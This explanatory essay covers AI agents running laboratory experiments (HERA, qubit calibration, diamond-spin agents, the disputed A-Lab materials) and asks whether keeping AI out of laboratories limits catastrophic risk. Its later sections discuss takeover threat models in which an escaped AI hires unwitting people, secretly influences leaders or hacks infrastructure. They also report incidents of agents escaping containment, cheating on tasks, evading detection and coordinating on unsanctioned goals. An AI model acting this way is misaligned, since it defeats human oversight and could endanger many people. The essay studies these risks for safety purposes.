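An agent in DiscoverPhysics works much like a physicist who writes instructions for a technician. It describes an experiment in text, and the simulator carries it out and returns the measurements as text. The simulator ran every model's experiments perfectly, so the large differences between models came from how they chose experiments and interpreted the results. Together, these are a substantial part of an experimenter's skill, and they do not require touching the apparatus. The Nanjing experiment divided the work the same way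 with real equipment, but its software chose a design once and did not have to react to results.

The skill also includes building the apparatus and making it work. The Nanjing team had to make photons from different crystals indistinguishable, which can be assumed in a simulation. Several of the detector designs need two lasers to stay precisely in step, which may be difficult with current technology. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection, so finding a better layout in a few hours would not by itself get the next detector built much sooner.

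Working through other people also takes time. GPT-6 Astra used about 39 turns per run in LongChang, which would take about eight weeks if a technician carried out one turn per working day. Robots could shorten this. A technician who sent back only the requested readings could also leave out something important, since GPT-6 Astra discovered the paused force from a movement it had not asked about.

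## What autonomous control of a laboratory adds

An AI system that works through technicians has to wait for them. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses a measurement, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. This cycle can run overnight if necessary. By late 2026, AI agents were running real physics apparatus this way, and several groups had published detailed records of what the agents did and when people had to step in.

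### The loop and who can interrupt it

HERA is an agent that measures the electrical resistance of devices made of graphene (carbon in sheets one atom thick) at temperatures close to absolute zero. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, describe how it works at Stanford University and SLAC, a US national laboratory. A person writes a brief that gives the goal and supplies data sheets for the device and the instruments. The agent then goes round a loop:

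1. Choose: it decides what to measure and writes the code, with its reasons, in a notebook that the operator can read.
2. Execute: the code sets the voltages, the magnetic field and so on.
3. Measure: the instruments record the resistance.
4. Update: the agent analyses the data in a second notebook and revises its conclusions.
5. Repeat, until it can answer the brief at a stated level of confidence.

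The operator can interrupt this loop at any time by halting a measurement or withdrawing permission. The operator also loads the device's safe limits beforehand, and a setting outside them produces an error before any hardware moves. The agent needs permission for operations listed in the brief, and it must stop and ask if it identifies a possible risk to the device. In a stricter mode, the agent writes each measurement but the operator starts it.

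Other laboratories keep the agent further from the apparatus. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose chemical measurements, but laboratory software checked every request, and a researcher had to approve the overall campaign before anything ran. The agent still noticed failed sample transfers and found the best-performing reagent. The agent in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) also had no direct access to its hardware. An AI can therefore use results to choose the next experiment without controlling the equipment, as long as something else carries out its choices promptly.

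### Levels of control

Researchers have proposed several scales of laboratory autonomy, some modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six and warns that these levels measure how much people intervene rather than the quality of the science. The first paper puts the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, one level below full autonomy, but Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, puts it at the top. The lower rating seems right, because people gave the A-Lab its list of targets.

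What matters most is who chooses each measurement and who starts it:

| Level of control | Who chooses the next measurement | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person, using the AI's suggestions | A person | The entanglement experiment in Nanjing |
| Script | People, before the run | A machine | An X-ray scan that covers a sample point by point |
| Step-by-step approval | The AI | A person | HERA in its stricter mode |
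| Bounded control | The AI, within limits that people set | The AI | HERA in its autonomous mode, the A-Lab |
| Open-ended research | The AI, which also picks the question | The AI | None fully, though a diamond laboratory in Yokohama, Japan, comes close |

Only the last two levels count as autonomous experimental control.

### Graphene, qubits and diamond

Gomez and colleagues tested whether HERA could determine how the sheets in a stack of graphene are arranged, a question with a definite answer. Each sheet is shifted sideways relative to the one below, and the pattern of shifts affects how the stack conducts electricity. An expert measured two devices, one with three sheets and one with four, and worked out the pattern in each. He sealed his answers so that neither HERA nor its operator could see them.

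HERA reached the same answers as the expert, with the same confidence. Nobody intervened during the measurements on the four-sheet device. On the three-sheet device, HERA stopped because it detected a leaking current, and continued after the operator judged the leak acceptable. Two matches are not much evidence, though. There were two possible patterns for one device and three for the other, so random guessing would get both right one time in six.

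The team then asked HERA to look for superconductivity in a different device, which the expert already knew to be a superconductor. HERA ran six sessions over six days. In the second, it wrongly concluded that the device did not superconduct, because it had not tried the strongest electric fields the device could safely take. The operator pointed this out in one message, and HERA then found the effect. If nobody had known the answer, the false result might well have gone uncorrected. The researchers added a rule to search the whole safe range before concluding that something is absent, and later sessions succeeded without help.

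Calibrating a quantum computer is more routine work, and speed matters more there. The computer's basic units, called qubits, each need their own settings. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, had an agent set up a processor with 112 qubits and compared the results with an expert's:

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | roughly 19 to 24 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Qubits with a valid energy-loss time | 112 | 108 |
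| Median energy-loss time (microseconds) | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing time | 110 | 102 |
| Median dephasing time (microseconds) | 14.4 | 7.9 |

A qubit's dephasing time is how long its quantum state keeps a predictable phase, so longer is better. The expert tuned each qubit to the magnetic setting where outside noise disturbs it least, but the agent only got near that setting. The agent may therefore have been faster partly because it tuned the qubits less precisely.

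The agents in the diamond laboratory had the most autonomy, because they also chose the question. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo that had different roles, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and acting as principal investigator. They worked with tiny defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwave pulses. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator agent rejected 75 proposals, many of which repeated the same few ideas, before accepting one.

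Each spin responds to the pulses slightly differently, and the apparatus detects only the average. The agents asked how many calibration measurements they would need to predict the response to any sequence of up to L pulses. The accepted proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements are enough, and the principal investigator then proved that the minimum is L² + 1. For three pulses, this proof reduced the number from 91 to 10.

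To test this, the agents planned to make ten calibration measurements and use them to predict four others. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation between the measurements would have given the same predictions. In the revised design, interpolation predicted that a certain combination of the four signals would be zero, while the agents' law predicted a nonzero value.

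The first full run met all ten accuracy targets, but the agents classed it as inconclusive. Checks built into the run had failed because the signal drifted upwards by 7.6% over the morning. It then jumped 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The agents were partly to blame because they had replaced a plan to alternate measurements in random order every 66 seconds with ten-minute blocks, which made the run more sensitive to drift. They went back to short blocks in random order and measured for another six hours. The law predicted 0.0397 ± 0.0013 photon counts per shot, and the result was 0.0400 ± 0.0004.

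This is a real result, but not a new law of nature. The formula follows from accepted quantum theory if each spin's errors stay constant during a sequence. The experiment supports the prediction for one piece of diamond. People built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set the safety limits.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory seemed to have made the first large set of discoveries without people at the bench. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Software identified the products and chose new recipes when the old ones failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) initially reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

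Leeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. One of their main objections was that the computed targets put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in real materials two similar elements often share the same positions at random, which is called disorder. Ordered and disordered versions of a material can have X-ray patterns that are hard to tell apart, and many of the supposedly new ordered compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

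Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a human could analyse the samples better but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to Chemistry World. The journal later published *Author Correction*, in which the researchers explain that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found the results for four products inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 36 successes out of 57.

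Even after correction, the A-Lab's results are an impressive demonstration of automated chemistry. It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them worked. But most of this success depended on the literature, since models trained on published recipes supplied the successful ones for 30 of the 36 compounds. The dispute was mainly about how the A-Lab judged the outcome, the last step of a discovery, which it had also automated. Later systems have more safeguards at that step. HERA had to match a sealed answer, and the diamond laboratory set its criteria before taking data.

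### Speed, number of trials and cost

The clearest advantage of an automated loop is that it doesn't have to wait for people. HERA's pause over the leaking current lasted 11.4 hours, almost as long as a complete session on the four-sheet device, which took 13 or 14 hours. A laboratory where people had to approve every step would spend much of its time waiting. Automation helps most when each measurement depends on the result of the previous one.

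A machine can also run more trials, but only if the experiments are small, similar and easy to set up. The A-Lab could try 353 recipes because each one needed the same kind of powder, furnace and X-ray measurement. People made HERA's graphene devices by hand and cooled them before the agent started.

Costs are harder to compare. Once an automated laboratory exists, an extra trial adds little labour, but building one can be prohibitively expensive, as James Zou of Stanford points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). He adds that automation works mostly for some kinds of chemistry and becomes much harder with animals. Connecting an agent to instruments that a laboratory already owns, as with HERA, costs much less. The expert needed only a few hours to write the instructions for the superconductivity search. People then spend their time on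 checking. Grading 151 of the agents' claims from the graphene sessions took the expert 8 to 12 hours.

### Does an AI need its own experience of failure?

Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, argues that an AI that only analyses other people's data should not count as a scientist. In her view, it has to suggest an experiment, see what happens and try again, because that is how people learn what causes what. Ideally, she would also give it records of how real projects go wrong and get repaired, because by the time researchers have a clean table of results, they have already dealt with most of the difficulties an experimenter needs to learn about.

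Amodei imagines an AI that could control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. Many professors run productive laboratories without touching the equipment, but most of them spent years doing experiments first, so the comparison partly supports Constantin. Students also mention without being asked that a pump sounds odd, which a technician following written instructions might not do.

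The HERA tests help to settle this because the researchers could withhold the laboratory's experience from the models. Members of the laboratory had compiled 29 recipes, about 45,000 words in all, from old notebooks and published papers, with help from a language model. The recipes explain how to measure things and what a measurement does or doesn't prove. Gomez and colleagues gave the four-sheet device to two models, with and without the recipes.

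Both models chose sensible measurements with or without the notes, but without them they took too little data to support their conclusions. One got the pattern wrong, and the other got it right partly for bad reasons. In every session on this device, the agent also began by misreading a pair of peaks in the resistance, which no recipe covered. The notes kept that mistake from affecting the conclusion about the pattern because they specified which evidence to rely on.

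This suggests that an AI needs the lessons of past failures but can get them second-hand. *Vibe Calibration* also supports this. An expert first supervised every step the agent took on a single qubit. On a 16-qubit device, the agent called for help only when it met an unfamiliar error, and each repair was added to its written instructions. It then calibrated the 112-qubit processor without help. Some groups also have agents rehearse. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), researchers used simulated runs on old data to improve an agent's instructions before it took real measurements.

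Constantin's argument is strongest for new kinds of apparatus, because nobody has yet made the mistakes that the notes would warn about. Automated laboratories in general are still weak at finding faults, and according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), they cannot yet recover from them reliably. The diamond laboratory shows that agents can trace a subtle fault if someone has built in the right checks, but it is much less clear that they would notice a fault that no check was designed to catch.

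### How much faster a project gets

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go into thinking (reading, calculating, planning and analysing) and 60 into experiments:

| | Thinking (days) | Experiments (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Experiments take half as long | 40 | 30 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
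| Both | 0.4 | 30 | 30.4 | 3.3 |

Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 60 days of experiments, so it could speed up the project by at most about 1.7 times. Halving the experiment time would save 30 days, which is 30 out of 100 if the thinking is slow but 30 out of about 60 if it is fast. So the smarter AI systems become, the more there is to gain from faster experiments.

An AI that chooses better measurements may need only half as many, which could halve the time the experiments take even if people run them all. Autonomous control adds most when the delays between measurements take up more time than the measurements themselves.

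Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a similar idea into an economic model in which research consists of many tasks and the slow ones hold back the rest. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 1% better speeds up progress by about 0.2%. The machines' share of spending also falls as they improve, because the laboratory shifts money to the tasks that are still slow.

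A survey from September 2026 suggests that many scientists are already running into this limit. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists about their use of AI, and they reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and collecting data. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

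The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it covers all of science, not just physics. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, since many of the added hypotheses may not be worth testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for an experiment without good reason to expect a result. An AI that can rank hypotheses well would therefore help even without more robots.

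### Why large facilities gain less

The Large Hadron Collider took 28 years to go from the first workshops to the discovery of the Higgs boson, but it had collided protons at high energy for only a little over two of those years. If autonomous control had halved the time spent on collisions, the discovery would have come about a year earlier. Even that gain is unlikely, because the collider already ran day and night and automatic triggers already selected the collisions. Halving the random error of a measurement takes about four times as many collisions, and an AI running the collider can't supply them unless it makes the beams more intense.

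Agents are of some use at accelerators. Le Houx cites one that turns requests in ordinary language into control scripts at the Advanced Light Source, a machine in California that produces bright X-rays. This saves the operators work, but the facility's users still have to share a limited number of hours of beam time.

The users may gain more than the operators. A visiting group typically gets 48 to 96 hours of beam, and Le Houx estimates that a standard scan spends over 99% of that time on uninteresting parts of the sample. In a 72-hour visit, that leaves about 43 minutes of useful measurement. A program that aimed the beam at the right places could collect far more useful data in the same time. But this gain comes from choosing where to measure, and the facility's existing machinery could make the chosen measurements.

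Autonomous control is needed when an experiment changes too fast for people to follow. Suppose a crack grows through a battery material at a thousandth of a millimetre per second, and researchers want to track its tip to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The tip moves that far in 100 milliseconds. Le Houx recommends reacting ten times faster than the process itself, which leaves 10 milliseconds to record an image, interpret it and move the beam. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network takes 80 milliseconds, so even an automatic system would have to use smaller images or process them beside the detector.

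Le Houx rules out full autonomy at shared facilities. An agent that drove a motor too far could destroy a unique sample or damage equipment that other groups are waiting to use, and every visiting group brings a different experiment. He recommends that agents manage the measurements while a person can veto any major change of plan.

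## Whether keeping AI out of the laboratory limits catastrophic risk

HERA and the other laboratory agents worked inside limits that people had set. A stricter policy would have AI write only theory and leave all the physical work to people. That would still leave at least three routes to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. An AI's result could be dangerous as soon as somebody knows it. People who intend harm could build something that an AI designed. People could also build an AI's design without understanding what it was for.

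### A result that is dangerous to know

The clearest recent case comes from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret. Like deriving the gluon formula, it needs no laboratory, though it isn't physics. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Anyone who finds a quick way to solve one and has a suitable computer can read the messages it protects.

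Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would solve some of the math problems that today's encryption relies on. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted replacements, called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Both standards use structured lattices, in which a small part of the grid determines much of the rest. This shortens the keys but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

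On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that unreleased Claude models had uncovered it. As the lattice grows, the cost of the new attack rises much more slowly than the cost of earlier ones, but it starts very high. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 operations, where n is the size of each structured block, and a new one takes 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)²:

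| n | Old attack (operations) | New attack (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack takes less computation only in the last row. The real standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks early, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. It concludes that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". NIST (2026) made its own assessment and remains confident in the standards.

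CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation it needs at n = 256. But publication also helped defenders, because other findings in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices and standards bodies can now prepare alternatives. The cryptographers welcomed the work and asked AI companies to report the systems that had resisted attack as well as those that had not.

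Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of findings differently. The companies disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote three US agencies as saying that the discoveries affect some systems in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

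Keeping the models out of laboratories would have made no difference here. Protection depends on secrecy and on replacing the weak systems quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Secrecy helps only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and both companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Because of the announcement, researchers everywhere also now know that there are weaknesses to find.

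Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, when Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold measurements suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. A group in Paris published its own results anyway. Those measurements did no harm by themselves, since somebody still had to build a reactor or a bomb. Most physics is like this, because using a dangerous theory about matter usually takes materials and people. An attack on encryption, by contrast, can do damage as soon as somebody runs it on a computer.

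### Designs for people who intend harm

In 1964 Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design one using only public sources. The aim was to learn whether a country with limited resources, the "Nth country" to join the nuclear powers, could do the same. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the project, with the design removed.

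David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use open literature and unclassified computer support. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they wrote a description of it, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back.

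A group of physicists once designed a nuclear bomb by reading the literature, proposing tests, waiting for the results and revising their design. Working part-time, they took three years instead of the planned one and put in about three person-years of effort. After their last briefing, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. An AI without a laboratory could work in almost the same way.

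The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that people can design a nuclear weapon without handling apparatus themselves. It is weaker evidence that a small country could have produced a working weapon, because the people who supplied the test results already knew how real weapons behave. A real Nth country would have had to find equivalent expertise or do the tests itself. James Frank, who compiled the report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. Livermore's strict hiring had put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. An AI could reduce the need for such talented physicists by supplying the same ability to anyone who asked.

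AI without a laboratory would help less with obtaining the materials for a nuclear weapon. The project's report estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build, in the prices of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. If 300 people worked there for a year, the three person-years of design would be about 1% of the combined labour. Making the design free would hardly change the cost of the project. The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and Nautilus counts only five countries that have acquired them since the experiment began. (South Africa also built some and later dismantled them.) A weapon made from common materials would not have this barrier, so a good design would be a much larger part of the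 work.

Frank raised another obstacle. He thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints, although many people believed after the war that a few pages could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. Weapons laboratories rely on practical skills that people learn from colleagues. This obstacle is weaker against AI than against stolen documents, because a language model can answer questions as the work goes along. HERA's tests also showed that a laboratory can write down a good deal of its practical experience in a form that a model can use.

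The physicists said they had an advantage over the scientists of the 1940s because they knew a bomb could be built. Dobson later said that "we knew it could work". The public warnings about internet cryptography give other researchers the same kind of advantage, even though the companies have kept the methods secret.

### Hired hands

In the Nth Country Experiment, everyone involved knew what the design was for. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not need helpers who knew its purpose. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines one with only an internet connection. It orders custom materials from commercial firms, then pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know the customer is an AI to combine them. This produces a tiny machine that can build better machines, after which the AI no longer needs people. He presents this as a lower bound because he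 thinks a real superintelligence would find a better plan.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* without relying on futuristic technology. An AI that had escaped human control but still depended on human labour could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, secretly influence leaders, or hack important infrastructure. They note that the head of an organization can already do the whole job remotely. Even an AI confined to one computer has some influence through the people who read its answers.

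Large numbers of people can do skilled work without knowing its purpose. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped make material for the atomic bomb, and most of them learned what it was for only when the first bomb fell. But the managers at Oak Ridge did know, and they had the backing of a government that could buy whatever the project needed and keep outsiders away.

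A hidden AI would lack that protection, so obtaining materials is one difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, and governments control the most dangerous substances. This objection is strong against plans that need rare materials but weak when ordinary ones are enough, as with the weapons in the previous example.

Testing is a more general difficulty. Complicated devices seldom work the first time, and an AI that cannot try its design has to get every step right by reasoning. Suppose a plan has 20 steps:

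- If each step has a 90% chance of working without a test, the whole plan works about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).
- If each step has a 99% chance, it works about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

The disagreement is largely about which of these numbers a superintelligence could reach. Existing data often cannot decide between theories, but that matters less here because the laws that govern ordinary matter are well known. The obstacle is calculating what they imply. Silicon is among the most thoroughly studied materials, yet a standard approximation puts its band gap at about 0.6 electronvolts instead of the measured 1.1 or so, an error that would badly mislead an engineer who relied on the calculation.

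Yudkowsky's side can cite AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein shapes from data biologists already had, much sooner than many researchers had expected. A smarter AI might find similar shortcuts for other materials. However, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures measured over decades, and predicting a protein's shape is easier than designing a machine that works. The need for tests is therefore a serious obstacle for today's systems. It is less certain to be one for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much better than ours its approximations would be.

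The last difficulty is time, since a plan that needs people to run dozens of rounds of testing will take months. The delay gives people a chance to notice something odd, but only if they are looking, and a patient AI might not mind waiting. A long plan with many suppliers is more likely to be noticed than a short one, so the protection that time offers depends on how much testing the AI needs. If it needed only one attempt, there would be very little to notice.

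### People as a brake and a point of inspection

Having people run the experiments slows an AI down and lets someone refuse. Bengio and colleagues want proposed experiments checked for safety before anyone runs them. The person doing the experiment may also notice a hazard that the instructions left out.

Keeping AI out of the laboratory works best as a safeguard when the experiment needs rare equipment. Nobody could build a particle collider for an AI without thousands of people finding out. When the equipment is common, the safeguard depends on whether the person doing the experiment understands the request, and that is getting harder. Adhikari's team needed months to understand one of the detector designs that software had given them, though a technician could have safely assembled a small part of it in an afternoon. Checking that a step is safe to perform is much easier than finding out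 what the finished device will do.

Laboratories also have reasons to hurry. Bengio and colleagues describe AI companies as competing fiercely because human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, by one estimate. They compare the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both sides risked nuclear war to gain an advantage. Ordinary laboratories face a weaker form of this pressure. Scientists with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses will be tempted to approve experiments after a glance, and a laboratory that reads every proposal will fall behind one that lets the software start experiments itself.

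Laboratories also have to refuse dangerous requests almost without exception. Suppose an AI, or a person using one, sends the same dangerous request to 200 laboratories, and each would refuse it 99% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one will probably accept. Laboratories could improve these odds by warning one another about suspicious requests, but they would still struggle to catch someone who split the work into harmless-looking pieces and sent each to a different laboratory.

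Keeping AI out of the laboratory therefore limits catastrophic risk, but how much depends on the threat. It does nothing to prevent a mathematical attack on encryption. When people intend harm, their technicians are willing to help, so the useful safeguard is control over materials. Keeping AI out of the laboratory helps most when an AI must work through people who would object if they knew the purpose of the work. However, those people have to recognize the danger, and they are less likely to do so the better the AI hides it.

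### An AI that predicts without pursuing goals

Keeping an AI out of a laboratory limits what it can reach. Bengio and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a system called Scientist AI that has no goals. Its world model proposes theories that explain the available observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

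"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI, the system the paper proposes, would have the intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. It would be trained only to match the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to change the world in whatever way earns more reward.

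Such a system could still take part in experimental science by recommending experiments. Suppose it considers two theories equally likely. Theory A predicts a positive result in experiment 1 with 90% probability, and theory B with 10%. For experiment 2, the probabilities are 60% and 50%. On average, experiment 1 would supply about 0.53 of the 1 bit of information needed to tell which theory is right, and experiment 2 about 0.007. The AI can calculate this from its own probabilities and recommend experiment 1, which people then carry out, adding the result to the data. Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate program to suggest informative experiments, because nobody could list all the possible ones, and screening its suggestions for danger.

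They also argue that a hidden goal should be unlikely to enter the system's theories. In their approach, a theory loses half its starting probability for every extra bit it takes to describe. A goal that added only ten bits would make the theory 1,024 times less probable, and would worsen any predictions it interfered with. This is reassuring if training comes close to the correct probabilities, but they acknowledge that a real neural network only approximates those probabilities and that the danger needs more research.

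Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a formal argument. The training data would distinguish "somebody claimed this" from "this is true", so the system would treat a person's wish or lie as evidence about that person. Their theorem concerns harms that could not happen by accident, because they would require the system to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Under certain assumptions about the training, it is unlikely to produce such a system, since few possible systems behave like that and nothing in the training favours them.

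The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished method. It also measures safety against what the data imply, so it could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The theorem does not cover human misuse, and the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues names the two main dangers. A person could ask the system for help with a weapon, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A simple program could run the same loop with no person involved. A human-run experiment has a similar structure, and the difference is whether somebody judges each answer before acting on it.

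Their remedy is to use another copy of the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an answer will cause harm and blocks the answer if the estimate is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The work is still at an early stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organization, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system.

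### Whether systems that act learn better

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the main argument against this approach in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before anyone proposed Scientist AI. A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an agent AI acts itself. He argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to read each answer and act on it, so a company that removes the person gets faster and cheaper results.

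The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculation to try next and when to stop, while a system that only receives data has to learn from whatever arrives. The strongest models in DiscoverPhysics had this advantage when they chose their own experiments.

In experimental physics, though, Scientist AI could keep most of this advantage, because it would choose the experiments and people would run them. It would mainly lose the speed of a closed loop.

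Gwern's point is harder to answer when a system is choosing what to think about. Writing a long proof means deciding thousands of times which approaches to try or abandon, and a system trained to make those decisions well has learned to pursue at least a small goal. Bengio and colleagues would put these choices into ordinary program code around the predictor, where people could inspect them. Nobody has yet shown that this can match the best agents. If it can't, companies will have a strong incentive to keep using agents.

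Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The agents did this through computers, so a rule that kept them away from laboratory equipment would not have stopped them.

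### Misuse and autonomous action as separate dangers

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would require. These generally separate the risk of a model helping people do harm from the risk of it causing harm on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for automating AI research.

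It makes sense to separate misuse from the risk of a model acting on its own because they call for different safeguards. A company can counter misuse by training its model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations, closing accounts and protecting the model from theft. It can contain a model that acts on its own by limiting the model's permissions, as HERA's operators did, monitoring its actions and making sure that people can shut it down. Keeping AI out of the laboratory is a limit on the model's permissions, and it does little to stop a person from asking for a design and building it.

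The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses don't clearly belong in either category. Researchers at the companies found them while testing their own models, and nobody has reported any misuse. The remaining danger is that the findings will leak or somebody will rediscover them, so safeguards have to cover results as well as models. Anthropic and OpenAI are restricting who can see the findings and adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

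The two dangers can also combine. A person might misuse a predictor by turning it into an agent, which may later do things that person never intended. Safeguards against only one danger can miss the other. A model that refused every request for help with weapons could still act on its own, and a predictor with no goals would still answer a terrorist's question accurately unless a guardrail blocked it.
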